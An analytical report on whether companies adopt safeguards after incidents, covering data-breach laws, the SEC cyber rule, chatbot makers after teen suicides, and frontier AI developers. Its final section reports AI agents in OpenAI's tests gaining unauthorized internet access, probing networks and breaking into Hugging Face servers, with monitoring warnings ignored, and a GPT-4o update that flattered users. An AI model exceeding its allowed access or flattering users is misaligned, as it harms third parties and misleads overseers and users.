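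The breach affected the whole chain, so no untouched stores could serve as a comparison group. Hydari and colleagues compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch if a Lowe's was nearby, so sales should have fallen more at the Home Depot stores close to one. A large bank supplied records of debit card purchases for the nine weeks before the news and the eleven weeks from then on. The estimated effect on sales was zero.

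Hydari and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws may be ineffective because the main punishment the laws rely on did not happen. Their evidence is too imprecise for such a broad conclusion. The margin of error for sales runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, so the study could easily have missed a 10% loss. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that was equally large at both groups of stores, for instance if customers everywhere put off a purchase.

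But Home Depot's managers don't seem to have expected customers to leave. When the company warned investors about the financial risks of the breach, it listed liabilities, litigation and repairs but not lost sales. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study by Janakiraman and colleagues of another retailer, where only one sales channel was breached. Customers spent less in that channel but moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded with time.

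A breach still costs money in other ways. Buckman and colleagues cite a combined cost of more than $550 million for the breaches at Target and Home Depot, which is less than 1% of Home Depot's sales in a single year.

### What investors do

Investors may react more strongly than customers, at least to breaches at small companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) studied 54 reports of serious incidents that 36 listed companies had filed by November 2025. Share prices fell an average of 3.07% between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%. Block did not subtract movements in the wider market, which could explain some of the change, but the gap between small and large companies is wide.

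If this pattern is typical, the risk that disclosing a breach will lower their share price gives the largest listed companies little reason to invest in safeguards. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an older study by Hilary, Segal and Zhang, which also found that the market's overall reaction to breaches was statistically significant but economically small.

Investors can also reward companies for protecting themselves. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examined companies that disclosed their security investments, using letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a source of outside pressure to disclose. These companies could then borrow and raise money from shareholders more cheaply. This gives a company a reason to invest even if no one has been hacked, but only if it is willing to discuss its security publicly.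 Unbreached companies tend to say less after a competitor's breach.

### Newer software, more encryption and more security officers

Murciano-Goroff measured whether companies kept their web server software up to date, which is an inexpensive safeguard. Web servers usually reveal the name and version of their software to anyone who visits, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, had kept this information. Murciano-Goroff used these records for 213,810 companies from 2000 to 2018.

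The main estimate uses only about 14,000 to 15,000 of these companies' websites, all running Apache, a free program that administrators had to update themselves. The sites belonged to businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes. A florist in Ohio is unlikely to have customers in California, so it makes a better comparison than a national retailer. Murciano-Goroff also left out the states that border California.

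After California's law, companies there used software that was 10 to 15 days (0.33 to 0.49 months) newer than it otherwise would have been, or about 2% of the software's average age. The law had no detectable effect among users of Microsoft's server program, but Microsoft's version numbers were too coarse to show small updates.

Murciano-Goroff reports a larger effect, of about 7% to 8%, at companies with more than 250 employees, but the published numbers are inconsistent. In the version that uses only visible software numbers, the effect is 0.33 months for all companies, 0.49 for smaller ones and 1.53 for larger ones. The figure for all companies should lie between the other two. A misprinted sign would explain this, but would also mean that large companies responded less than small ones, so it is safer not to rely on this result.

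Companies responded much more visibly to a warning about a specific danger. When a security flaw was discovered in Apache in July 2002, many companies inside and outside California installed the latest version. The average age of server software dropped so sharply that Murciano-Goroff had to start the analysis after this date to keep the flaw from distorting the results. Most of these companies had probably not been hacked through the flaw, but they knew that they used the affected software and that the new version would fix the problem.

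The laws may have led companies to improve other safeguards more than they improved server updates. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws did not require them to report the loss of encrypted data. Encryption can make stolen data useless, though it does not keep intruders out. The exemption gave hospitals a clear reward for buying a particular safeguard, without their having to wait for customers or investors to react. A hospital might also encrypt its data mainly to avoid reporting a breach, and take less care over who can unlock it.

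*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) found that after states passed their laws, companies were more likely to increase their security investments and to have a cybersecurity officer. Their cost of equity, the return shareholders demand for the risk of owning the company, fell on average. It fell less at companies that had already acted to manage their cyber risk, as one would expect if the laws made the other companies safer.

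Share prices also rose on key dates in the passage of the laws. If investors had expected the laws to bring only paperwork and lawsuits, prices should have fallen. Ashraf and Sunder argue that the laws pushed managers to reduce risks that shareholders wanted them to reduce anyway. If they are right, some companies were spending less on security than would have been best for their own profits, even without counting their customers' losses.

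### Did breaches become rarer?

Studies have found conflicting results on whether the laws reduced breaches. One difference-in-differences analysis of individual firms found significantly fewer breaches after the laws, especially at firms that relied on sensitive customer data. Firms covered by the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with information technology backgrounds and to fix weaknesses in their technology controls.

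Vaaler and Greenwood found that state laws requiring companies to report breaches had no significant effect on the number of breaches or on how many records each one exposed. They compared states from 2005 to 2019, using records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects reports of breaches. They describe their results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the margins of error are narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely. The results were the same for different kinds of firm, breach and law.

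They also measured identity theft using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. Between 2005 and 2010, identity theft fell after the laws took effect, which agrees with a 2011 study by Romanosky and colleagues that found a 6.1% reduction. Over the full 15 years, the effect disappeared. People may have paid less attention to breach notices as the notices became common, or the later laws may have added little because large companies already had to notify people in most other states.

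### Why the studies disagree

Some of the results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A company can invest more without having noticeably fewer breaches if the extra investment is small. In Murciano-Goroff's data, companies with older server software were more likely to be hacked. If old software caused all of that difference, making it about 2% newer would lower the odds of being hacked by less than half a percent. No study of breach counts could detect such a small change. Encryption would not lower the number of breaches much either, since it mainly protects data after an intruder gets in.

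The two findings about the number of breaches are harder to reconcile, partly because the laws affect how many breaches become public. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public hears about 40 of them. A new law reduces the total to 80, but the public now hears about half of them. The number of publicly known breaches is still 40, so the law appears to have done nothing, even though it prevented a fifth of all breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates may therefore be precise for publicly known breaches but wrong for breaches as a whole.

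This problem makes the laws look less effective than they are, so it could explain a finding of no effect but not a false finding of success. The laws would falsely appear to work only if they led companies to hide more breaches than before. That seems unlikely in general, although a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet.

The Clearinghouse's records also start in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and the same year that ten other states' laws did. They contain nothing about California before its law and very little about those ten states before theirs. The records are therefore least informative about the early laws, which may well have had the largest effect because they were the first to expose national companies to public reporting.

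Hydari and colleagues note that difference-in-differences estimates can be biased when laws take effect at different times. The usual regression compares states that have just adopted a law with a group that includes states that adopted one earlier. If companies in the earlier states are still improving because of their own laws, the improvement in the newer states looks too small. It is unclear how much this affected Vaaler and Greenwood's results.

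Finally, an effect on some companies can fail to show up in a state's total. The analysis that found fewer breaches tracked individual firms, and the reductions were largest at those with the most sensitive data. A state's total also includes many organizations that had less reason to respond to the law.

### Laws with different requirements

The 51 laws differ considerably. By Vaaler and Greenwood's classification, 33 apply when an intruder acquires data, 14 when an intruder merely gains access to it, and four only when the data has been misused or is at risk of misuse. Some require companies to report to the state's attorney general, and some let the people affected sue.

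*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) estimated the effect of each kind of requirement on reports of identity theft. It used a method called synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose reports had followed a similar path before the law changed.

| Requirement | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
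| Report breaches of encrypted data too | About 10% fewer |
| Notify the people affected (the basic requirement) | About 3–5% fewer |
| Let the people affected sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Report even breaches with a low risk of harm | About 5% more |

Notifying a regulator may work better than notifying customers because a regulator can investigate and recover money for the victims. A customer notified of a breach can do little to find out whether the company was careless. This matters for AI incident reporting laws, which often require companies to report to the government rather than to the public.

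The increase in identity theft reports from disclosing low-risk breaches is surprising. People who receive many harmless warnings may start to ignore the serious ones. But Kesari measured reports, not thefts, so the extra warnings may instead have led more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Miller and Tucker found that exempting encrypted data led hospitals to encrypt more, while Kesari found less identity theft where states removed the exemption. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be right if the exemption encourages companies to buy encryption and also lets them leave a breach unreported even when thieves can get around the encryption. A law could keep the incentive to encrypt by exempting a company only if the key that unlocks the data is safe.

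Buckman and colleagues studied whether stricter laws prevent repeat breaches. They counted a law as stricter if it included a right to sue, and as weaker if it exempted paper records, encrypted data or low-risk breaches. Stricter sanctions reduced later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the provision.

Every company in their sample had already had a publicly known breach. The result therefore suggests that a strict law makes companies learn more from their own incidents, but it doesn't show how such a law affects companies that have never had one. It may still be consistent with Vaaler and Greenwood's finding that laws with a right to sue did not reduce breaches overall, because the companies in the sample had only 3.6 further recorded breaches per 100 companies per year, and even halving that rate would prevent fewer than two. Some of the reduction may also come from companies not reporting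 breaches, because a company that has been sued once knows what another announcement could cost.

Buckman and colleagues assigned each breach to the law of the state where it happened, although which law applies depends on where the customers live. They defend this choice by noting that about 92% of the breaches were at small, medium-sized or local organizations, such as hospitals and schools, whose customers mostly live nearby.

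### The SEC's rule for listed companies

State laws are mainly for consumers, but in 2023 the SEC adopted a rule for investors. It requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risks and who oversees them. The SEC justified the deadline partly with research showing that markets react badly to news of breaches, according to the University of Maryland's *SEC cites Smith research new cybersecurity disclosure rules public companies*.

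*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, found that after the rule took effect, companies told investors about breaches far sooner after discovering them. Their first reports were shorter and less specific, but companies were more likely to update them. Share prices reacted more strongly to these reports than to other breach announcements, even after accounting for the severity of the incidents.

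Companies still report many incidents outside the category that the rule created. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified companies' reports by their content and found 309 about cybersecurity incidents, of which only 48 used the new category for material incidents, Item 1.05. Even since the rule took effect in December 2023, companies have filed about two thirds of such reports under other headings, mostly a catch-all category. They may have judged that these incidents were not material or wanted to avoid the label. Block's study of share prices included only reports in the new category, so it probably missed most of the incidents that companies disclosed.

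The yearly descriptions seem to have had less effect on investors. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analyzed 3,440 of them from 2024, the first full year. Companies wrote new material about their security governance rather than just moving old warnings, but Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* reports that markets hardly reacted. A company might still improve its security because it has to describe it in public. One objection to the requirement is that it probably shames companies into changing their practices, when its purpose is only to inform investors. These studies don't show whether that happens, because they measure what companies wrote and how investors responded, not what companies spent.

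The rule may not last in its present form. In January 2026, the SEC announced that it would reform its wider disclosure requirements to cut immaterial information (Taft, *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). In April, five banking and financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal both parts of the cybersecurity rule or narrow them significantly (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). Earlier petitioners argued, according to LexBlog, that public reports conflict with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims, and that the rule's narrow provision for delaying a report interferes with police investigations.

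These objections have some merit. If a company announces an attack four days after judging it to be material, the intruders may still be in its systems. The government could use a confidential report to warn other likely targets without alerting the attackers, but such a report would not expose the company to pressure from customers or investors.

Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) shows that the agenda listed October 2026 as the date for a proposal to "rationalize" disclosure practices. The proposal the SEC published on November 13 concerns executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The cybersecurity rule therefore appears to remain in force as of early December, and changing it would normally require a proposal, public comment and a final vote.

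## Chatbot makers after the deaths of young users

The state breach laws let researchers compare thousands of companies. The closest comparison available for AI covers only the few companies that make chatbots teenagers turn to for companionship or advice. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers, and the dates of the lawsuits and of the companies' safety announcements are public. If AI companies learn from each other's incidents, OpenAI and Meta should have strengthened their protections for minors soon after the first family sued Character.AI.

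No court has ruled that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, its partner and co-defendant, agreed to settle the first suit and several related ones on undisclosed terms.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented companions. The company had some protections before anyone sued. Its terms had banned glorifying suicide since at least October 2023, and US users had to be at least 13, according to Dupré, in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*.

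The company already had a warning from a competitor's case. In March 2023, a Belgian widow alleged that her husband had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai, a similar app. Within seven months of that report, Character.AI had a ban on glorifying suicide. The ban may have been a response, but it may also predate the report, and such rules are common on social apps.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died on February 28, 2024, after months of talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Garcia sued the company in Florida on October 22. According to her suit, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), the company made two changes between his death and the filing. In June it introduced voice calls with its characters, which Garcia argues made it even harder for children to tell fiction from reality. Around August it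 stopped marketing the app as suitable for children under 13.

The second change shows that Character.AI tightened at least one rule before the first lawsuit. But the change came at about the same time as a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI could just as well have been preparing for the deal as responding to the death. It is also unclear when the company learned of the death.

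The day after Garcia sued, Character.AI posted its condolences with a link to a list of new safety features, as TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports. One was a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention hotline if they typed certain phrases. The company said it had added the pop-up "recently". Such a feature would be hard to build in a day, so the company probably started work before the suit became public, perhaps because it knew a suit or a news story was coming.

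On December 12, 2024, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers that was less likely to produce sexual or otherwise sensitive content. Two Texas families had sued the company three days earlier (*Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, 2024), but the company said it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Garcia's earlier suit is therefore a more likely trigger than the Texas suit.

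Character.AI announced its largest change on October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued and 20 months after her son's death. It said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by November 25. The ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It is easier to classify as a substantive response than the pop-up, which required little of the company, because Character.AI gave up the main activity of about two million users.

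### OpenAI

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but many people also confide in it. Before any family sued over a young user's death, OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. The company had also trained its models to direct people who mentioned suicide to sources of help.

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son died in April 2025. On August 26 they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility.

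OpenAI does not appear to have announced any major new protection specifically for teenagers in the ten months between Garcia's suit and the Raines' suit. About three weeks before the Raines sued, it announced reminders to take breaks from long chats, but these were for users of all ages.

About a month after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company released controls that let parents link their accounts to their children's. It also began sending dangerous conversations to human reviewers. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in late October, with help from mental health experts, to better recognize distress.

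OpenAI may have considered Garcia's case irrelevant because her son had formed a relationship with a fictional character, while ChatGPT was mainly a tool for work and homework. The Raines' allegations suggest that the two products were more alike than their marketing implied.

### Companies that acted without such a lawsuit

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its chatbots though it faced no known lawsuit over a young user's death. In mid-August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. About two weeks after the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. It announced parental controls in October and said in January 2026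 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

Meta is therefore a counterexample to the idea that companies act only after being sued themselves, but it is weak evidence that they learn from competitors. Its changes came ten months after Garcia sued Character.AI and just after an embarrassing story about Meta itself.

Google provides a better example of caution before an incident. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot called Meena. Around 2020, Google rejected attempts to release Meena because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to press reports cited in Garcia's complaint. No death or lawsuit had prompted this safeguard. But the founders left in 2021 and released a similar product themselves, so Google's caution did little to protect the public. Google then supplied Character.AI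 with computing services, paid for its technology and became a defendant in Garcia's suit.

Anthropic is another counterexample. It has required users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18 since it opened the service to the public in 2023. Excluding minors probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company whose main product is entertainment popular with teenagers, because Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses. An age limit in the terms also does little if nobody checks users' ages.

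### Comparing the lags

The table measures the time to each change from both Garcia's suit, which was a warning to the whole industry, and the first suit against the company itself over a young user's death. For Character.AI, these are the same suit.

| Protection | Announced or released | Months after Garcia's suit | Months after the company's own first suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: hotline pop-up | October 2024 | 0 | 0 |
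| Character.AI: teen model | December 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Character.AI: ban on open-ended chats for minors | October 2025 | 12 | 12 |
| Meta: new rules for chats with teenagers | August 2025 | 10 | No known suit |
| OpenAI: parental controls | September 2025 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenAI: model better at recognizing distress | October 2025 | 12 | 2 |
| Meta: suspension of AI characters for teenagers | January 2026 | 15 | No known suit |

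The timing of OpenAI's parental controls is the clearest evidence that a company's own case matters more than a competitor's. OpenAI released them one month after it was sued, but 11 months after Garcia sued a competitor.

But Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI may instead have been responding to something that affected the whole industry in autumn 2025. All three announced major protections between late August and late October that year, although families had first sued them at different times or not at all. If each company had been responding mainly to its own case, the announcements should have been more spread out.

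### Too many possible triggers

Several events could have prompted the new safeguards. After the Raines sued in August, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven chatbot companies, including all three, to provide information about their products. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, dates the orders to September. Garcia (2025) testified to a US Senate committee on September 16. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on October 13, and on October 28 two senators announced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

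Consecutive events on this list are at most four weeks apart, so an announcement by Character.AI on any day in September or October would have looked like a quick response to one of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) suggested that the company had legal motives for the ban because it came "shortly after a lawsuit". That may be right, but Garcia had sued a year earlier, and newer suits were only one of several pressures.

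The order of events can mislead in other ways. Safeguards take time to develop, so the trigger may be much earlier than the most recent event, as with the teen model. A company may also add a safeguard because it expects a lawsuit or a law, so the safeguard comes first. Axios describes AI companies as racing to add their own safeguards before regulators imposed theirs. A difference-in-differences analysis also needs similar companies that the events did not affect, but the FTC's orders and the news coverage reached most of the large chatbot makers at once.

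Character.AI's explanation gives only limited evidence of what prompted the ban. The company said it had seen "recent news reports raising questions" and had received questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to. According to Futurism, the announcement also cited no internal safety research, so there is no sign that the company's own monitoring prompted the ban.

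Futurism also notes that Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, defended the app in August, saying that his six-year-old daughter loved using it. If this reflected the company's plans, the decision came later, and events from late August onwards are more likely to have triggered it than Garcia's suit or the May ruling that let most of her claims proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind). But executives often defend a product in public while reconsidering it in private. Anand had also been in the job only since June, so the change of leadership may have mattered too.

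One small case offers better evidence that publicity prompts safeguards. Dupré tested the hotline pop-up soon after Character.AI announced it and found that many explicit statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it. The company did not answer her questions, but after she sent them, several of the phrases began to trigger the pop-up. It is hard to think of another reason for the timing. This fits the finding that breached companies hire more security staff when the press pays attention, though adding phrases to a list is a much smaller step than banning minors.

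Internal emails and meeting notes could answer more of these questions than dates can. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, but Character.AI settled Garcia's suit before a trial. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the same month. That case or the Raines' lawsuit may still reveal what managers knew and when.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. The law took effect in January 2026 and lets people harmed by a violation sue. The California Department of Public Health calls the law's safeguards the first of their kind in the country, although New York had already passed a narrower law on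 AI companions that took effect in November 2025.

Neither law forbids minors from using companion chatbots, so neither required Character.AI's ban. The laws could still have influenced the decision by making teenagers more expensive and legally riskier to serve. The Senate bill is closer to what Character.AI did, because it would ban these chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Character.AI could not have planned its ban in the day after the senators announced the bill, but it may have known the bill was coming.

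California's law may be most useful as a source of data. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The health department will review the reports and make recommendations. Most of what the public now knows about how well these safeguards work comes from journalists and campaigners.

### Do the protections work?

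In the first tests, Dupré held 16 conversations with Character.AI chatbots that claimed to help people in distress, and the hotline pop-up appeared in only three. Users could also close it and keep chatting. Futurism tested again several weeks later and found that little had changed. The company may have announced the pop-up mainly to appear safe, although a rushed first version would produce the same results.

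The teen model did not solve the problem either. In September 2025, nine months after Character.AI announced it, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported that its researchers had found 98 instances of violence, self-harm or harm to others in conversations on the platform. Campaigners looking for harmful replies will find more of them than ordinary teenagers do, so the count is a poor measure of how common such replies are, but it does show that the safeguards still had serious gaps.

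One reason may be that the safeguards conflict with what makes the product popular. Character.AI's models are supposed to create fictional worlds, and its interim chief executive told Axios in 2024 that they should be "fun to talk to". When the company restricted its chatbots, some users complained that the bots had lost their personality. A chatbot maker may therefore have a stronger incentive to keep its safeguards weak than a bank, which can install a better firewall without making its accounts less appealing to customers.

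Parents cannot link to an account they do not know about, so parental controls are least likely to reach children who hide their chatbot use. The first two suits against Character.AI concerned three children aged 11 to 17, whose parents all said they had not known their children were using it.

If a company bans minors, it doesn't have to make every conversation safe for them, but the ban works only if the company can identify who is a minor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban but that the age checks raised doubts. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that teenagers who had become attached to a chatbot might be at risk when they suddenly lost it, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI phased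 in the ban, limiting teenagers' chat time first.

There seems to be no public study of whether teenagers became safer after these changes. Even a good safeguard would leave many people at risk on a service as large as ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of them, it would still respond poorly to about 5,600 every week. The estimate covers all ages, and OpenAI has not established how many of the people it counted came to harm.

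### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

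Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees.

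The lawsuits may still have hastened Character.AI's end by discouraging investors, and the ban on minors may have reduced advertising revenue. The figures do not separate these effects, but they suggest that other chatbot makers should be careful about what they learn from the case. A competitor that thinks lawsuits bankrupted Character.AI has a strong reason to invest in safeguards, while one that reads the accounts may conclude that the company's main problem was the cost of computing.

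The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for a package that included users' chats. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They claimed that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

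Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, the company said that the buyer would keep the app running and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, so neither is final. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the app has never made a profit and once had two million teenage users.

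## Frontier developers before and after their own incidents

Frontier developers began publishing plans for handling dangerous AI capabilities in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Readers can therefore compare what the companies did before and after these incidents. Most of the record comes from the companies, so it is better evidence of what they announced than of how well those measures worked.

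### Safeguards adopted in advance

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2025) dates its own, the Preparedness Framework, to that December. A safety framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will require if tests find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One feature they share is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

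Publishing a framework takes little effort, so whether companies act on one matters more. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters against answers that would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. There had been no known attack of this kind, so this investment was proactive.

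The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, accepting some loss of performance. Moonshot lets anyone download its models, so after an incident it could not have added this safeguard to copies already downloaded.

OpenAI also prepared for hacking by AI before it had such an incident. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). It trained models to respond safely to harmful requests and planned an advisory group of security experts. These measures mostly protect against customers who misuse a model, but the incident seven months later arose from OpenAI's own tests.

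### Weaker commitments without an incident

Developers have also loosened their commitments when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and kept the central rules. The company does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. But the revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any relaxation publicly.

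Google likewise wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In May 2025, about a week before it activated the stronger protections for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it made a larger change, dropping its promise to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards could not be ready in time. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The revised policy also added regular public reports on risk, so it was not weaker in every respect.

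In these cases, competition weakened safeguards. A developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents little harm if a competitor releases an equally dangerous one, whereas a bank's firewall protects its accounts whatever other banks do. This argument for weaker safeguards has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and then the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

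New legal requirements have pushed in the opposite direction. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit those requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

### A missing test for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because standard tests and trials with users had gone well.

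OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although it knew about the problem, which researchers had documented in chatbots for years, and had a warning from its own testers. The company promised to add a test, and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, only after the public had seen the flattery in a released model. The "only after" claim fits this safeguard well.

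Outsiders can check part of this promise by testing whether newer models flatter their users. They can't easily check whether OpenAI has blocked a release over flattery, because blocked releases leave no public record.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the events, mainly from reports by the companies involved.

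By May 26, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed that the company's agents had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27, monitoring detected agents probing the network, but nobody stopped the test. The agents' activity later caused an outage. Staff removed the compromised system and revoked its credentials, then resumed hacking tests before anyone had worked out how the warning signs were connected.

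Between July 10 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI had been having its own near misses for weeks and had already invested in the monitoring that detected one of them, but it had no rule requiring it to stop a test after such a warning. Raftari also blames divided responsibility, because the testing, research infrastructure and company security teams each had different pieces of the relevant information. The June repairs resemble those of a defender who fixes only the weakness that was last attacked.

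A lack of safety methods does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Their report came out of a conference in May, so it did not assess the Hugging Face case, but the ignored warnings in that case are consistent with its argument.

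The Preparedness Framework did not help much either, because it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September, when it rated Astra Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

### Two triggers in August

OpenAI announced its main response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It attributed the changes to the break-in and to test results suggesting that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Some of the measures can be traced to one or the other. Reinforcement learning, which appears twice in the table, is training that rewards a model for good results.

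| Measure | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Pause in research runs where models could execute code or use internet tools | The break-in |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools | Astra's test results |
| Strictest security level for work involving Astra | Astra's test results |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |

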